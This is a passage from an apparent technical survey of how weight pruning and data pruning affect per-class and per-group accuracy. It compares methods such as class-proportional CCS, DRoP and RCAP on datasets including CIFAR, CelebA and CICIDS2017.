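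2. Training ends where the average loss is flat, but the loss of each group need not be flat there. The group gradients only have to cancel when weighted by group size. If one group has 90% of the data and another has 10%, the small group's gradient must be nine times as long.
3. Curvature depends on how close examples are to the decision boundary. If a two-class model gives an example probability $p$, the bound on curvature contains the factor $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at the boundary, where $p = 0.5$, and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Larger prediction errors also raise the bound.
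4. The same weight change can therefore raise the loss much more for a group that is small or has many examples near the boundary.

With more than two groups, cancellation alone does not guarantee that smaller groups have longer gradients. But Tran and colleagues found that pattern when they trained a network to classify ethnicity in UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. As they removed weights, accuracy stayed steady or rose for the group labelled "White", which had 42% of the images, but fell sharply for the group labelled "Others", which had 7%.

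The cancellation in step 2 also helps explain why the average can hide the damage. For a small change in the weights, the first-order changes in the groups' losses add up to zero when weighted by group size, so a small group's loss can rise a lot while a large group's loss falls a little. The opposite could equally happen, because the bound limits how much harm pruning can do but does not determine which group is harmed. The bound is also least reliable at high sparsity, where the weight change is no longer small, and it does not model fine-tuning.

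Based on the bound, Tran and colleagues propose training the network so that every group has the same gradient length and the same largest curvature as the whole dataset. Calculating these at every step takes too much computation for large networks, so they instead require each group's average loss to equal the overall loss. They add a penalty for each violation and adjust the penalties during training. They applied this method before pruning, after pruning or both.

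In one UTKFace experiment, Tran and colleagues used a small network to classify ethnicity and compared its accuracy across nine age groups. At 90% sparsity, applying the remedy after pruning cut the gap between the best and worst groups from 13.4 to 5.0 points, but average accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%. The worst group can have gained at most 4.7 points and may have gained nothing, so much of the smaller gap came from other groups getting worse. At 70% sparsity, the same remedy slightly widened the gap. In their plots for larger networks, the remedy produced smaller gaps than ordinary pruning with similar accuracy.

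### Damage that depends on the pruning recipe

Weight pruning does not always increase inequality. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) also used CelebA and removed 90% to 95% of the weights without a significant rise in bias, though bias rose more clearly when they removed more than 95%. They measured bias mainly by how much a model exaggerates correlations in the data, such as the one between being male and having a double chin. They attribute their better results to longer training and to global pruning, which ranks all the network's weights together instead of removing the same fraction from every layer. Training one network on all 40 labelled attributes also helped.

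Part of that bias came from a shifted decision threshold. Sparser networks predicted the less common value of each attribute too rarely. When Iofinova and colleagues reset the thresholds so that the predicted frequencies matched the true ones, the bias almost disappeared at sparsities up to 90%.

Results for language and speech are also mixed. Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto tested 18 compression methods and settings on the language model BERT in *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* and found that compression did not always hurt minority subgroups. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) removed layers from a speech recogniser. Removing the first two lowered the overall word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1%. With more layers removed, the gap between genders widened, the gap between social classes persisted, and the gap between age groups narrowed because results for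 the better-served group got worse.

*Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) gives the clearest case of a faulty pruning method. It trained small convolutional networks to sort network traffic into 34 classes, then removed 80% of the weights in every layer. Average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 55.2%. Macro-F1, which counts every class equally and penalizes both missed records and false alarms, fell by half, from 0.542 to 0.271. Seventeen classes each lost at least 10 points of accuracy, and each loss exceeded the ordinary variation between runs.

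The cause was the first layer, which has only 192 weights. Removing 80% of them left 38, and nearly half of the layer's 64 filters no longer received any input. Biswas tested this explanation by changing how the pruning was done:

| Version of the network | Macro-F1 | Damaged classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.542 | – |
| 80% removed from every layer | 0.271 | 17 |
| The same, but with the first layer left whole | 0.529 | 2 |
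| 80% removed by one global ranking | 0.527 | 0 |
| 80% removed from every layer, then normalisation statistics recomputed | 0.502 | 1 |

The last repair recomputes the running averages that the network uses to rescale its internal signals, without changing any weights. A few of these averages had become badly wrong during fine-tuning.

Leaving the first layer unpruned prevented about 95% of the loss in macro-F1 on this dataset and about 75% on a second one. Biswas warns against treating either share as a constant and limits the explanation to small models for tabular data, with a tiny input layer and a rule that removes the same fraction of weights from every layer. The explanation does not cover large image networks, where the first layer has thousands of weights and standard pruning software leaves it unpruned. The two classes that pruning still harmed when it skipped the first layer were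 both flooding attacks that are easy to confuse with similar attacks, which fits the account based on closeness to the decision boundary.

### Which explanations apply to data pruning

Rare classes and examples near the boundary are vulnerable to data pruning as well as to weight pruning. In the earlier model with two classes and one threshold, if one class is ten times as common as the other, the rare class's density curve is ten times as high as the common class's at the best threshold. A small move of the threshold therefore changes the rare class's error rate by ten times as much as the common class's. These changes nearly cancel in the average error, as in Tran and colleagues' argument, whether the threshold moves because weights were removed or because examples were.

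Findings about which classes lose the most accuracy are less likely to carry over from weight pruning to data pruning. *Sparse but Not Simpler* found that, at 90% sparsity, two methods of choosing weights damaged largely the same classes, with a rank correlation of 0.81. In data pruning, switching from keeping the hardest examples to dropping them can reverse which classes lose most.

The bound also doesn't transfer directly to data pruning, because it compares a trained network with a slightly altered copy. After data pruning, the final model is usually trained from new random weights, and its trained weights may be far from those of the full-data model.

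Lost capacity can explain the harm from weight pruning but not from data pruning, which leaves the network's capacity intact. Hooker and colleagues suggest that networks use most of their capacity to represent unusual examples, so removing weights harms those examples first. The remedies therefore differ. Fine-tuning on the full dataset can restore some of what a sparse network has lost, and protecting a small layer can prevent the loss. Neither protecting layers nor adding weights can replace the images that data pruning has deleted from a class.

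*Explore and Establish Synergistic Effects Between Weight Pruning and Coreset Selection* (2025) combines data pruning and weight pruning in one training process. But none of the studies of class accuracy described above applies both to the same model, so it is unclear whether the accuracy losses simply add up. The gradient argument suggests that they could compound. If data pruning reduces one of two classes from 10% of the training data to 2%, its gradient at the end of training goes from nine times to 49 times as long as the other's, which could make the class lose more accuracy when weights are removed. Mild keep-hardest selection might make a hard class less vulnerable by increasing its share of the data.

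An experiment could settle this by training four versions of a model: one with no pruning, one with each kind alone and one with both. For a class with accuracy $r$, the quantity to measure is

$$(r_{\text{both}} - r_{\text{data}}) - (r_{\text{weights}} - r_{\text{full}})$$

A negative value would mean that weight pruning lowers the class's accuracy by more points after data pruning than before it. The experiment would also need to fix which data the sparse network is fine-tuned on, since fine-tuning on the full dataset could undo some of the effect of data pruning.

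## Keeping every class's original share

The simplest way to keep the original class proportions is to rank the examples within each class and remove the same fraction from every class, instead of applying one cutoff to the whole dataset. This needs only the class labels and works with any difficulty score. In experiments, it has raised accuracy on some datasets and lowered it on others.

### Equal numbers, equal fractions and floors

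People use "class balancing" for several different rules. Suppose a dataset has $N$ examples in $K$ classes, with $N_k$ examples in class $k$, and pruning keeps a fraction $d$ of all examples.

- Equal numbers: every class keeps $dN/K$ examples.
- Equal fractions: class $k$ keeps $dN_k$ examples.
- A floor: every class keeps at least some minimum, and a ranking of the whole dataset decides the rest.

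When all classes are the same size, as in CIFAR-10, keeping an equal number of examples from each class is the same as keeping an equal fraction. When class sizes differ, a small class may have too few examples to supply an equal number. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) handles this by repeatedly dividing the shortfall among the other classes until the counts are as close to equal as the data allow.

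In their main ImageNet experiments, Sorscher and colleagues required each class to keep at least half of the images it would keep if every class were cut by the same fraction, or $0.5\,dN_k$. If a dataset is cut to 80% of its size, a class of 1,300 images would keep 1,040 under equal fractions, so its minimum is 520. The class can still lose 60% of its images while the dataset loses 20%. Replacing 0.5 with 0 removes the constraint, and replacing it with 1 gives equal fractions.

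A floor this low matters only when the cutoff prunes classes very unevenly. In the earlier two-class example, keeping the hardest half of the data left 31% of the easy class, which is above the floor of 25%. Keeping the hardest tenth left 3% of the easy class. The floor would raise that to 5% and lower the percentage kept of the hard class from 17% to 15%.

Sorscher and colleagues got worse ImageNet results without the floor, and they considered class balancing essential to maintaining performance. With mild pruning, though, the benefit can be small. When they kept 80% of the images using their label-free cluster score, top-5 accuracy (how often the true class is among the model's five best guesses) was 90.5% with the floor and 90.1% without it. When they kept 70%, it was 89.5% with the floor and 89.4% without it. Both differences are smaller than 0.54 points, which is two standard deviations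 of the variation between their runs, so neither is clear. They left the best size for the floor to future work.

### The class-proportional algorithm

Tsai and colleagues combine equal fractions with a fixed minimum number of examples. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Multiply the size of the dataset, $n$, by the fraction to keep and round down. This is the total budget $B$.
2. Give each class $c$, with $n_c$ examples, a budget of $B\,n_c/n$, rounded down, or the minimum $m$ if that is larger.
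3. If the class budgets add up to more than $B$, go through the classes from largest to smallest and take one example from the budget of each class that is still above $m$. Repeat until the total fits.
4. Fill each class's budget by running an ordinary selection rule on that class alone.

The last step can use any rule for choosing examples. Tsai and colleagues tried keeping the hardest examples, keeping a window of the ranking, and CCS. The class-proportional version of CCS cuts the same percentage of hardest examples from each class, so a 1% cut would remove six or seven of the 652 Web Attack XSS records in CICIDS2017 instead of the whole class.

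Keeping the same fraction of every class can still remove small classes entirely, so each class also needs a minimum number of records. Removing 99.9% of the same dataset's 2,830,743 records leaves 2,830. Any class with fewer than about 1,000 records would then keep less than one record, which rounds down to zero, and four kinds of attack would disappear. Sorscher and colleagues' floor would not prevent this, because half of that share also rounds down to zero. Random selection from the whole dataset would not reliably keep these classes either, since it has a 52% chance of missing every XSS record and a 99% chance of missing all 11 Heartbleed records.

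Tsai and colleagues do not report the minimum they used. The table is based on an assumed minimum of 10, with the whole dataset treated as training data.

| Class | Records | Equal numbers | Equal fractions | Equal fractions, minimum 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2,273,097 | 230 | 2,272 | 2,255 |
| DoS Hulk | 231,073 | 230 | 231 | 214 |
| PortScan | 158,930 | 230 | 158 | 141 |
| DDoS | 128,027 | 230 | 127 | 110 |
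| DoS GoldenEye | 10,293 | 230 | 10 | 10 |
| Six other attacks | 1,507 to 7,938 each | 230 each | 1 to 7 each | 10 each |
| Web Attack XSS | 652 | 230 | 0 | 10 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 36 | 0 | 10 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 21 | 0 | 10 |
| Heartbleed | 11 | 11 | 0 | 10 |

Raising ten small classes to the minimum puts the total 68 records over budget, so step 3 removes 17 from each of the four largest classes. This cuts the budget for benign traffic by less than 1% and the budget for DDoS by 13%. Removing the excess in proportion to class size would make the percentage cuts more even.

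With the minimum, the selection is no longer strictly proportional. Heartbleed keeps 10 of its 11 records, while benign traffic keeps about one in a thousand. Difficulty scores hardly matter for Heartbleed, since the algorithm can leave out only one record.

Keeping an equal number of records from each class would change the data far more. Benign traffic would fall from 80% of the records to 8%, and a classifier trained on that data would probably flag more harmless traffic as an attack. If its false-alarm rate rose by one percentage point, it would wrongly flag about 22,700 more of the original benign records, compared with a total of 720 records for the four rarest attacks.

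### Results on security and medical data

Tsai and colleagues tested the algorithm on three collections of network traffic and two of medical images, using AUM as the difficulty score. They trained mostly small neural networks, because larger ones such as ResNet-18 learned too quickly to give informative scores. For the traffic data, they measured accuracy along with precision and recall on the attack classes. Precision is the fraction of attack predictions that are correct.

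On CTU-13, class-proportional CCS matched the accuracy of training on all the data even with 90% of the records removed. With 99% removed, it lost much less than ordinary CCS:

| Change from full data, in percentage points | Ordinary CCS | Class-proportional CCS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −7.59 | −2.58 |
| Precision on attacks | −4.57 | −0.49 |
| Recall on attacks | −4.11 | −0.19 |

They then compared the gain from class-proportional selection with their separability coefficient, which measures how much difficulty scores differ between classes. The gains below are the results for class-proportional CCS minus those for ordinary CCS, in percentage points, at the highest pruning rate tested on each dataset.

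| Dataset | Coefficient | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.067 | +1.06 | +4.87 | +1.98 |
| DermaMNIST | 0.082 | +1.21 | – | – |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.114 | +3.51 | +5.37 | +14.32 |
| BloodMNIST | 0.280 | +7.57 | – | – |
| CTU-13 | 0.489 | +5.01 | +4.08 | +3.91 |

Accuracy gains rise with the coefficient except for the last two datasets, which are in the opposite order. If the coefficient were unrelated to the gains, an ordering at least this close to a perfect match would still occur about 4% of the time. Pruning also kept 0.1% of the records in CICIDS2017 but 1% in CTU-13, so part of the pattern could come from how little data remained. Recall doesn't follow the pattern, since its largest gain is on the dataset with the middle coefficient of the three.

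Selecting within classes sometimes improves accuracy only about as much as changing the score does. On UNSW-NB15 with 90% of the data removed, selecting within classes gained 1.06 points. Class-proportional CCS reached 96.7% accuracy with AUM and 95.7% with EL2N, a difference of about one point.

The most striking result, a gain of 14.32 points in recall on CICIDS2017, does not show that the rare attacks benefited. Three common attacks make up 93% of all attack records, and the four that would round to zero make up 0.13%. If recall is calculated over all attack records together, nearly all of the gain must come from the more common attacks. If it is the average across the 14 kinds of attack, the four rare ones could account for the whole gain. Tsai and colleagues do not report recall for each attack, which would show whether the rare ones benefited.

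The CTU-13 result has a similar problem. Tsai and colleagues describe the task as separating botnet traffic from all other traffic. With only two classes, accuracy could hardly fall by 2.58 points while precision and recall fell by less than half a point, unless precision was already very low. The accuracy figure may therefore count the botnet scenarios separately.

### Equal fractions on CIFAR-10

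Zhang and colleagues found the opposite effect on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size. They tested three existing methods: EL2N with the hardest images kept, CCS, and selection by Effort, another difficulty score. All three normally rank the whole dataset, so they keep more images from some classes than from others. Zhang and colleagues compared each method with a version that kept the same fraction of every class, for example the hardest 30% of cats and of ships. Keeping equal fractions lowered average accuracy for every method at every pruning rate they tested.

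They concluded that the unequal shares were useful and that a good selection should not correct them. This is plausible for EL2N, because keeping the hardest images overall retains more images from classes the network finds difficult, such as cats. Keeping an equal fraction of every class replaces some of those images with ones from classes the network already classifies well.

The paper's other comparisons are less clear. BWS (best window selection) keeps each class's share and chooses a window of the difficulty ranking. On Food101, a set of food photographs with equal-sized classes, it was 1.6 to 3.5 points more accurate than ordinary CCS with a ResNet-18 network, but 0.3 to 1.1 points less accurate with ViT-Large, a much larger network. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, where the largest class has ten times as many images as the smallest, BWS reached only 70.1% with ResNet-18 when 90% of the images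 were removed, while CCS reached 84.1%. But BWS did better with 95% removed (77.1%) than with 85% removed (67.5%), which suggests that it chose bad windows at some pruning rates. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, the two methods were within 1.5 points of each other with ResNet-18. With ViT-Large and a stronger imbalance of 20 to 1, BWS was 1.5 to 5.9 points less accurate than CCS across all pruning rates.

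### How both results can hold

The selection rule explains part of the disagreement. Keeping the same fraction of every class leaves hard classes with fewer examples than the rule alone would if the rule keeps the hardest examples, and with more if it drops them. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because both studies tested CCS and reached opposite conclusions about it.

Class size probably matters more. With 90% of CIFAR-10 removed, an equal share is still 500 images per class, so a class can receive somewhat less without nearly disappearing. In CICIDS2017, several classes have only a handful of records left, or none. A common approximation is that the error from having too few examples falls as $1/\sqrt{m_k}$, where $m_k$ is the number kept from class $k$. Going from 10 examples to 20 then reduces this error about 210 times as much as going from 500 to 510.

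Zhao and colleagues use this kind of approximation to find the best allocation. Let $\pi_k$ be the weight of class $k$ in the accuracy measure and $c_k$ its complexity, meaning how many examples it takes to represent the class well. They minimise a bound on the error,

$$\sum_k \pi_k\,\frac{c_k}{m_k^{\gamma}}$$

for a fixed total number of examples. The exponent $\gamma$ is typically ½ for random selection. At the minimum, one more example must be worth the same in every class, which gives

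$$m_k \propto (c_k\,\pi_k)^{1/(1+\gamma)}$$

Suppose two equally complex classes make up 90% and 10% of both the training and the test data. Overall accuracy is highest when the kept examples are split about 81% to 19%, while the average of the two class accuracies is highest with an even split. Keeping the same fraction of each class would preserve the 90% to 10% split, which has too few examples of the rare class on either measure. That split would be best for overall accuracy only if the common class were three times as complex as the rare one.

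This helps explain both experiments. Keeping an equal fraction of every class is rarely the best allocation, but it is better than leaving some classes with almost no examples, which ordinary CCS risked doing on CICIDS2017. No class faced that risk on CIFAR-10, and the unequal shares there may have been closer to the best allocation than equal ones. However, the formula comes from an upper bound and assumes that training reweights the kept examples to match the class weights in the accuracy measure.

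The choice of measure also matters, though less than it might seem. Zhang and colleagues reported average accuracy on a balanced test set. Tsai and colleagues emphasised recall on attacks, but they also found higher overall accuracy on all five datasets. Worst-class accuracy would not necessarily favour equal fractions on CIFAR-10. With EL2N, equal fractions remove images from the hard classes, so worst-class accuracy could well fall more than average accuracy.

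Zhang and colleagues also compared keeping an equal fraction of every class with giving harder classes larger shares. The larger shares did better on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and on three balanced datasets. This is consistent with the findings of Tsai and colleagues, who compared equal fractions only with selection that ignores class.

### What equal shares cannot correct

Keeping an equal fraction of each class, with a minimum number of examples per class, ensures that every class survives pruning and nearly preserves the class proportions, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining examples are good. *HyperCore* (2025), which accounts for wrong labels when selecting data, points out that a fixed fraction per class cannot adapt to different amounts of noise. Suppose 30% of the labels in one class are wrong and 2% in another, and a perfect score ranks the mislabeled examples as hardest. Discarding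 the hardest 10% of each class leaves the noisy class with 22% wrong labels and needlessly removes 8% of the cleaner class's examples, all correctly labeled.

Even when every class keeps its original share, the choice of examples within each class can also change a classifier's errors. In the earlier one-threshold model, for example, keeping only the examples nearest to their class means left a gap between the classes, and the threshold could fall anywhere in it.

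Choosing at random within each class avoids that problem, but it keeps the original disparity between classes. The best threshold stays the same because the class proportions and the distributions within classes do not change. In the balanced example from Vysogorets and colleagues, the hard class's error remains at 12.1%, against 4.8% for the easy class. In a real network, weak classes can also lose accuracy because fewer examples remain, as happened with random pruning on CIFAR-100.

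Keeping the original class proportions also does not reliably give the best average result. In *Coreset Selection for Object Detection* (2024), random selection matched the original class ratios most closely, but the subsets with the closest ratios did not necessarily perform best. The paper suggests that a more balanced mix of classes may help when little data remains, although the sizes and numbers of objects in the chosen images could also explain the result.

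Keeping the original class shares can preserve a model's weakness on one class. *Improving Model Classification by Optimizing the Training Dataset* (Tukan, Mualem and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a logistic regression trained to predict income from census records, 24% of which belong to the smaller class. The average of the two class accuracies was 76.4% with all the data and 75.9% with 15% of it, chosen by a standard selection method that keeps the original class shares. When Tukan and colleagues searched for better class shares and sampling settings, the average rose to 80.2%. The search changed several settings at once, so the class shares may not account for the whole improvement.

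## Giving harder classes larger shares

Classes with low accuracy tend to stay that way when pruning keeps an equal share of every class, so several methods keep a larger share of the weak classes. The simplest is DRoP (Distributionally Robust Pruning), from Vysogorets and colleagues. It measures a preliminary model's error rate on each class and keeps a share of the class in proportion to that rate. In their experiments, networks trained on half of CIFAR-100 did better on the weakest class than networks trained on all of it, though average accuracy fell. A later comparison did not find the same gain.

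### How DRoP sets class quotas

DRoP works in five steps:

1. Train a query model on the full training set, for about a tenth of a normal run.
2. Measure its accuracy $r_k$ on each class $k$, using labelled examples outside the training set.
3. Set each class density in proportion to the class's error, $1 - r_k$.
4. If a class would need more than 100% of its examples, keep all of them and divide the excess among the other classes, again in proportion to error. Repeat until no class exceeds 100%.
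5. Fill each quota by choosing at random within the class.

If $N_k$ of the $N$ training examples belong to class $k$ and the overall density is $d$, step 3 gives

$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1-r_k)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}(1-r_k)$$

Because $Z$ is the average error, a class with average error keeps a fraction $d$ of its examples, and a class with twice the average error keeps $2d$.

Suppose three classes have 1,000 examples each and the query model's accuracies on them are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5.

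| Density | Accuracy 0.9 | Accuracy 0.8 | Accuracy 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 188 | 375 | 938 |
| 60% | 267 | 533 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 467 | 933 | 1,000 |

At 60% density, the formula initially assigns 225, 450 and 1,125 examples to the three classes. The hardest class has only 1,000, so DRoP splits the excess of 125 between the other two in the ratio of their errors, 1 to 2. The hardest class keeps five times as many examples as the easiest at 50% density, but only about twice as many at 80%, because DRoP can't change the class proportions much when it deletes few examples.

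In the two-Gaussian model, the best class sizes depend on how spread out the classes are. That is hard to estimate for a deep network, so DRoP uses class error instead. Class error is an imperfect substitute even in the two-Gaussian model. In the earlier example, where the errors were 4.8% for the easy class and 12.1% for the hard one, DRoP would keep 2.5 hard examples for each easy one, but the best ratio is 2. The errors would then be 11.2% for the easy class and 8.2% for the hard one. The easy class would now have the higher error, though it would still be below the hard class's original 12.1%.

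Vysogorets and colleagues took the labelled examples for step 2 from the test sets. In practice, these examples would often have to come out of the training set. The 50 images per class used for CIFAR-100 would be a tenth of its training data.

Small validation sets also make the quotas noisy. If a class has a true error rate of 10%, an estimate from 50 images has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so the quota could easily be 40% too large or too small. An estimate of zero is worse, because the formula then deletes the whole class. A class with 97% accuracy has a 47% chance of having no errors on 25 validation images. The published algorithm sets no minimum quota, but adding one would be simple.

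### What the quotas gain and cost

The table gives DRoP's worst-class accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The last two columns compare DRoP with ordinary random pruning at the same density, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Density | DRoP | Change in worst class | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (full data: 84.8 (92.8)) | 80% | 84.9 (91.8) | +2.7 | +0.1 |
| | 50% | 85.9 (89.5) | +5.8 | −0.1 |
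| | 30% | 82.1 (86.5) | +6.6 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (full data: 35.8 (70.0)) | 80% | 40.3 (68.0) | +7.3 | −0.2 |
| | 50% | 45.3 (63.7) | +15.2 | −1.1 |
| | 30% | 34.3 (57.2) | +9.6 | −1.9 |
| TinyImageNet (full data: 17.8 (61.6)) | 80% | 16.9 (58.1) | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| | 50% | 20.0 (51.3) | +10.0 | −2.3 |
| | 30% | 16.2 (45.8) | +7.5 | −2.0 |

Most of the fall in average accuracy comes from having less data. Cutting CIFAR-100 in half with the quotas lowers average accuracy by 6.3 points, but random pruning lowers it by 5.2 points. Compared with random pruning, the quotas raise the worst class's accuracy by 15.2 points and lower the average by 1.1, which makes them a good choice for someone who has to delete half of the dataset anyway.

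The choice is harder for someone who could keep all the data. On CIFAR-100, compared with training on the full data, DRoP raises worst-class accuracy by 9.5 points but lowers average accuracy by 6.3, which would mean about 630 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images. On TinyImageNet at 50% density, it gains 2.2 points on the worst class, which is less than one image in a class with 25 test images, and loses 10.3 on average. At 30% density, worst-class accuracy is lower than with the full data on all three datasets.

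Vysogorets and colleagues also found gains over training on the full data with the larger Wide-ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100. They then made imbalanced versions of TinyImageNet, with the largest class 2, 5 or 20 times the size of the smallest. On these versions, DRoP beat EL2N on both average accuracy and the class-level measures.

The quotas help less when examples within each class are selected by score. Adding DRoP's quotas to GraNd lowered worst-class accuracy in four of the table's nine combinations of dataset and density, while adding them to the forgetting count raised it in seven. GraNd already removes more examples from easy classes, so the quotas change its class sizes less, and they cannot correct which examples it removes within a class.

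### Whether reweighting would do the same

A larger quota for a hard class might only shift the decision threshold, so that the model predicts that class more often. Reweighting and logit adjustment can do this without deleting data. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each class by a chosen factor during training, and logit adjustment adds a constant to each class's logit, usually after training.

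The objection is entirely right in the two-Gaussian model. Counting each mistake on the hard class twice moves the threshold exactly as far as discarding half of the easy class, while keeping all the data. The weighted classifier reaches the same 9.1% error on both classes.

For deep networks, the main evidence comes from comparing DRoP with CDB-W, a reweighting method that measures each class's accuracy on held-out data after every epoch and weights the class by its current error. DRoP sets its class quotas in the same proportions. On CIFAR-100, CDB-W raised VGG-19's worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points using all of the data, while DRoP raised it by 9.5 points using half.

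Reweighting may be weaker because a large network can fit every training example. Chaudhuri and colleagues studied the linear version of this case, where positive weights do not move the largest-margin boundary but deleting examples can. Logit adjustment avoids this problem because it acts on the trained model.

Vysogorets and colleagues also used CDB-W to train on data already pruned with EL2N, and the class disparities were about as large as with the full data. When they instead used a query model trained with CDB-W to compute the EL2N scores, the disparities were among the worst in the study. They did not combine CDB-W with random pruning, an experiment that would show whether the quotas help beyond what reweighting achieves with the same amount of data.

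*Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (Pukowski and Osmani, 2025) separates the number of examples from their content. Pukowski and Osmani set class sizes by average AUM, so that harder classes get more examples. They first deleted between 33% and 75% of every class at random. From this smaller dataset they removed the easiest images of the easy classes, then added images to the hard classes until the total was about the same as before.

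When the added images were real ones restored from the deleted portion, the procedure amounted to pruning with larger quotas for hard classes. Compared with equal shares, it narrowed the gap in average recall between easy and hard classes by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 4 points on CIFAR-100. The improvement was similar at every pruning rate. Adding copies of images already in the dataset, which works much like giving those images larger weights, had about half as much effect on CIFAR-100.

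On the full datasets, they added artificial images from a diffusion model to the hard classes. Using the hardest of these images, they cut the gap from 4.3 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5 to 13.8 on CIFAR-100. Overall accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. Randomly chosen artificial images helped less consistently.

These results suggest that new examples of a hard class help more than extra weight on the old ones. But Pukowski and Osmani also found a sign of a shifted threshold. The networks predicted the hard classes more often, which produced more correct and more false predictions of those classes. Recall became more equal across classes, while precision became less equal. For instance, suppose a test set has 100 images of boys. If a model first labels 100 images "boy" and gets 51 right, then later labels 130 images "boy" and gets 60 right, its recall rises from 51%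 to 60% and its precision falls from 51% to 46%.

Classes with low recall in these datasets usually have low precision too. The correlation between the two was 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on CIFAR-100. A method that raises recall by predicting the weak classes more often will therefore tend to lower their precision.

Zhao and colleagues give a theoretical bound on the error of a model trained on pruned data that separates the two effects. One term depends on how well the kept examples represent each class, and another on the mismatch between the class proportions in training and in the accuracy measure. Reweighting after pruning can remove the second term, but it cannot replace the missing examples. On this view, quotas should be chosen to represent each class well, and the class proportions should be corrected by weighting the training loss.

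Neither DRoP nor hardness-based resampling has been compared directly with logit adjustment. A fair test would apply logit adjustment to the model trained on the full dataset, choose its constants with the same held-out labels that DRoP uses, and compare worst-class and average accuracy on the other half of the test set. If logit adjustment did as well as DRoP, the only reason to delete data would be to save storage or computation.

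### Updating the quotas during training

DRoP fixes its quotas before the final model starts training, so it cannot adjust them if the model later does poorly on a class that was easy. RCAP, a method from Hassan and colleagues, updates its quotas at every epoch. It bases them on the training loss, so it needs no held-out labels.

Let $m_j$ be the number of examples to keep from class $j$, $M$ the total, $p_j$ the class's share of the full data and $E_j$ the sum of the recorded losses in the class. The derivation minimises

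$$\sum_j \frac{p_j E_j}{m_j} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j m_j = M$$

As in the allocation problem of Zhao and colleagues, one more example must be worth the same in every class, so $p_jE_j/m_j^2$ must be equal across classes. This gives

$$m_j = M\,\frac{\sqrt{p_j E_j}}{\sum_i \sqrt{p_i E_i}}$$

As in DRoP, a class whose quota exceeds its size keeps everything, and the other classes share the excess.

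If the losses in the three-class example are proportional to the errors, their square roots are in the ratio 0.32 to 0.45 to 0.71. At 50% density, the classes keep about 323, 456 and 721 examples, compared with 188, 375 and 938 under DRoP. The hardest class keeps 2.2 times as many examples as the easiest, down from five times under DRoP.

The quotas may not stay this moderate. After the first epoch, RCAP sums the loss over the examples it has just used, so a larger quota also increases a class's sum. If the average loss in each class stayed fixed, the quotas would move to 249, 419 and 832 at the next update and then approach 188, 375 and 938, which are DRoP's quotas. In real training, the hard class's loss should fall as the model trains on more of its examples, which would reduce its quota again.

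This feedback also makes one step in the derivation weak, because that step holds $E_j$ constant while $m_j$ changes, even though adding examples to a class would increase the sum. The square root is therefore better seen as a reasonable rule than a proven optimum.

Within each class, RCAP draws example $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\phi_i/\beta}$, where $\phi_i$ is its most recent recorded loss. A larger $\beta$ makes these probabilities more even. Hassan and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each dataset and pruning rate, and performance at high pruning rates was sensitive to this choice.

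RCAP clips losses to limit the influence of extreme examples. Before training, it computes every example's loss under a network with random weights and uses the largest loss in each class as that class's cap. An untrained network that gives ten classes equal probabilities has a loss of about 2.3. With a cap of 2.3 and $\beta = 1$, an example with a loss of 6.9 is about nine times as likely to be drawn as one with a loss of 0.1, compared with about 900 times as likely without the cap. Hassan and colleagues reason that a loss above the cap may come from a wrong label or a corrupted image.

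### Why two studies of DRoP disagree

Hassan and colleagues also tested DRoP, under its earlier name MetriQ. The table gives worst accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The task on CelebA is again to recognise blond hair.

| Dataset | Full data | DRoP, 50% removed | RCAP, 50% removed | DRoP, 90% removed | RCAP, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1 (95.4) | 90.5 (92.8) | 90.6 (94.8) | 71.3 (76.3) | 85.1 (91.5) |
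| CIFAR-100 | 55.0 (77.9) | 54.0 (69.5) | 55.0 (76.9) | 11.0 (30.0) | 48.3 (70.9) |
| ImageNet | 20.7 (84.5) | 0.0 (71.8) | 24.0 (84.4) | 0.0 (70.2) | 26.0 (83.5) |
| CelebA | 90.1 (92.0) | 91.7 (93.1) | 92.3 (92.8) | 89.4 (91.1) | 91.2 (91.5) |
| iNaturalist | 69.7 (83.6) | 66.0 (84.2) | 66.4 (84.3) | 65.1 (78.3) | 68.5 (83.0) |

With half of CIFAR-100 removed, DRoP's worst-class accuracy was 54%, against 55% for the full data. CCS and TDDS, which are also static methods, both had a worst-class accuracy of 43.7%, with averages of 69.2% and 71.9%. DRoP's quotas helped the weakest class, but the gain only made up for the loss from having less data. In the original experiments, DRoP's worst-class accuracy was higher than with the full data, at 45.3% against 35.8%. The two studies agree better when DRoP is compared with other static methods.

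The choice of network probably explains part of the difference. With the full data, accuracy on the worst class was 34 points below the average for VGG-19 but only 23 points below for the later study's ResNet-18, so the quotas had less inequality to correct with ResNet-18. A stronger network does not always remove the benefit, since DRoP also helped Wide-ResNet-101. However, that network's worst-class accuracy on the full data was only about 45%.

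Chance could account for some of the rest, because the original gain of 9.5 points amounts to fewer than five of the 50 test images in a class. It is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since there were also improvements at 80% density and with the second network. The query model may matter too. Hassan and colleagues do not report which data they used to measure class errors for DRoP. If they used training data and a network that had nearly memorised it, the errors would be too small to give useful quotas.

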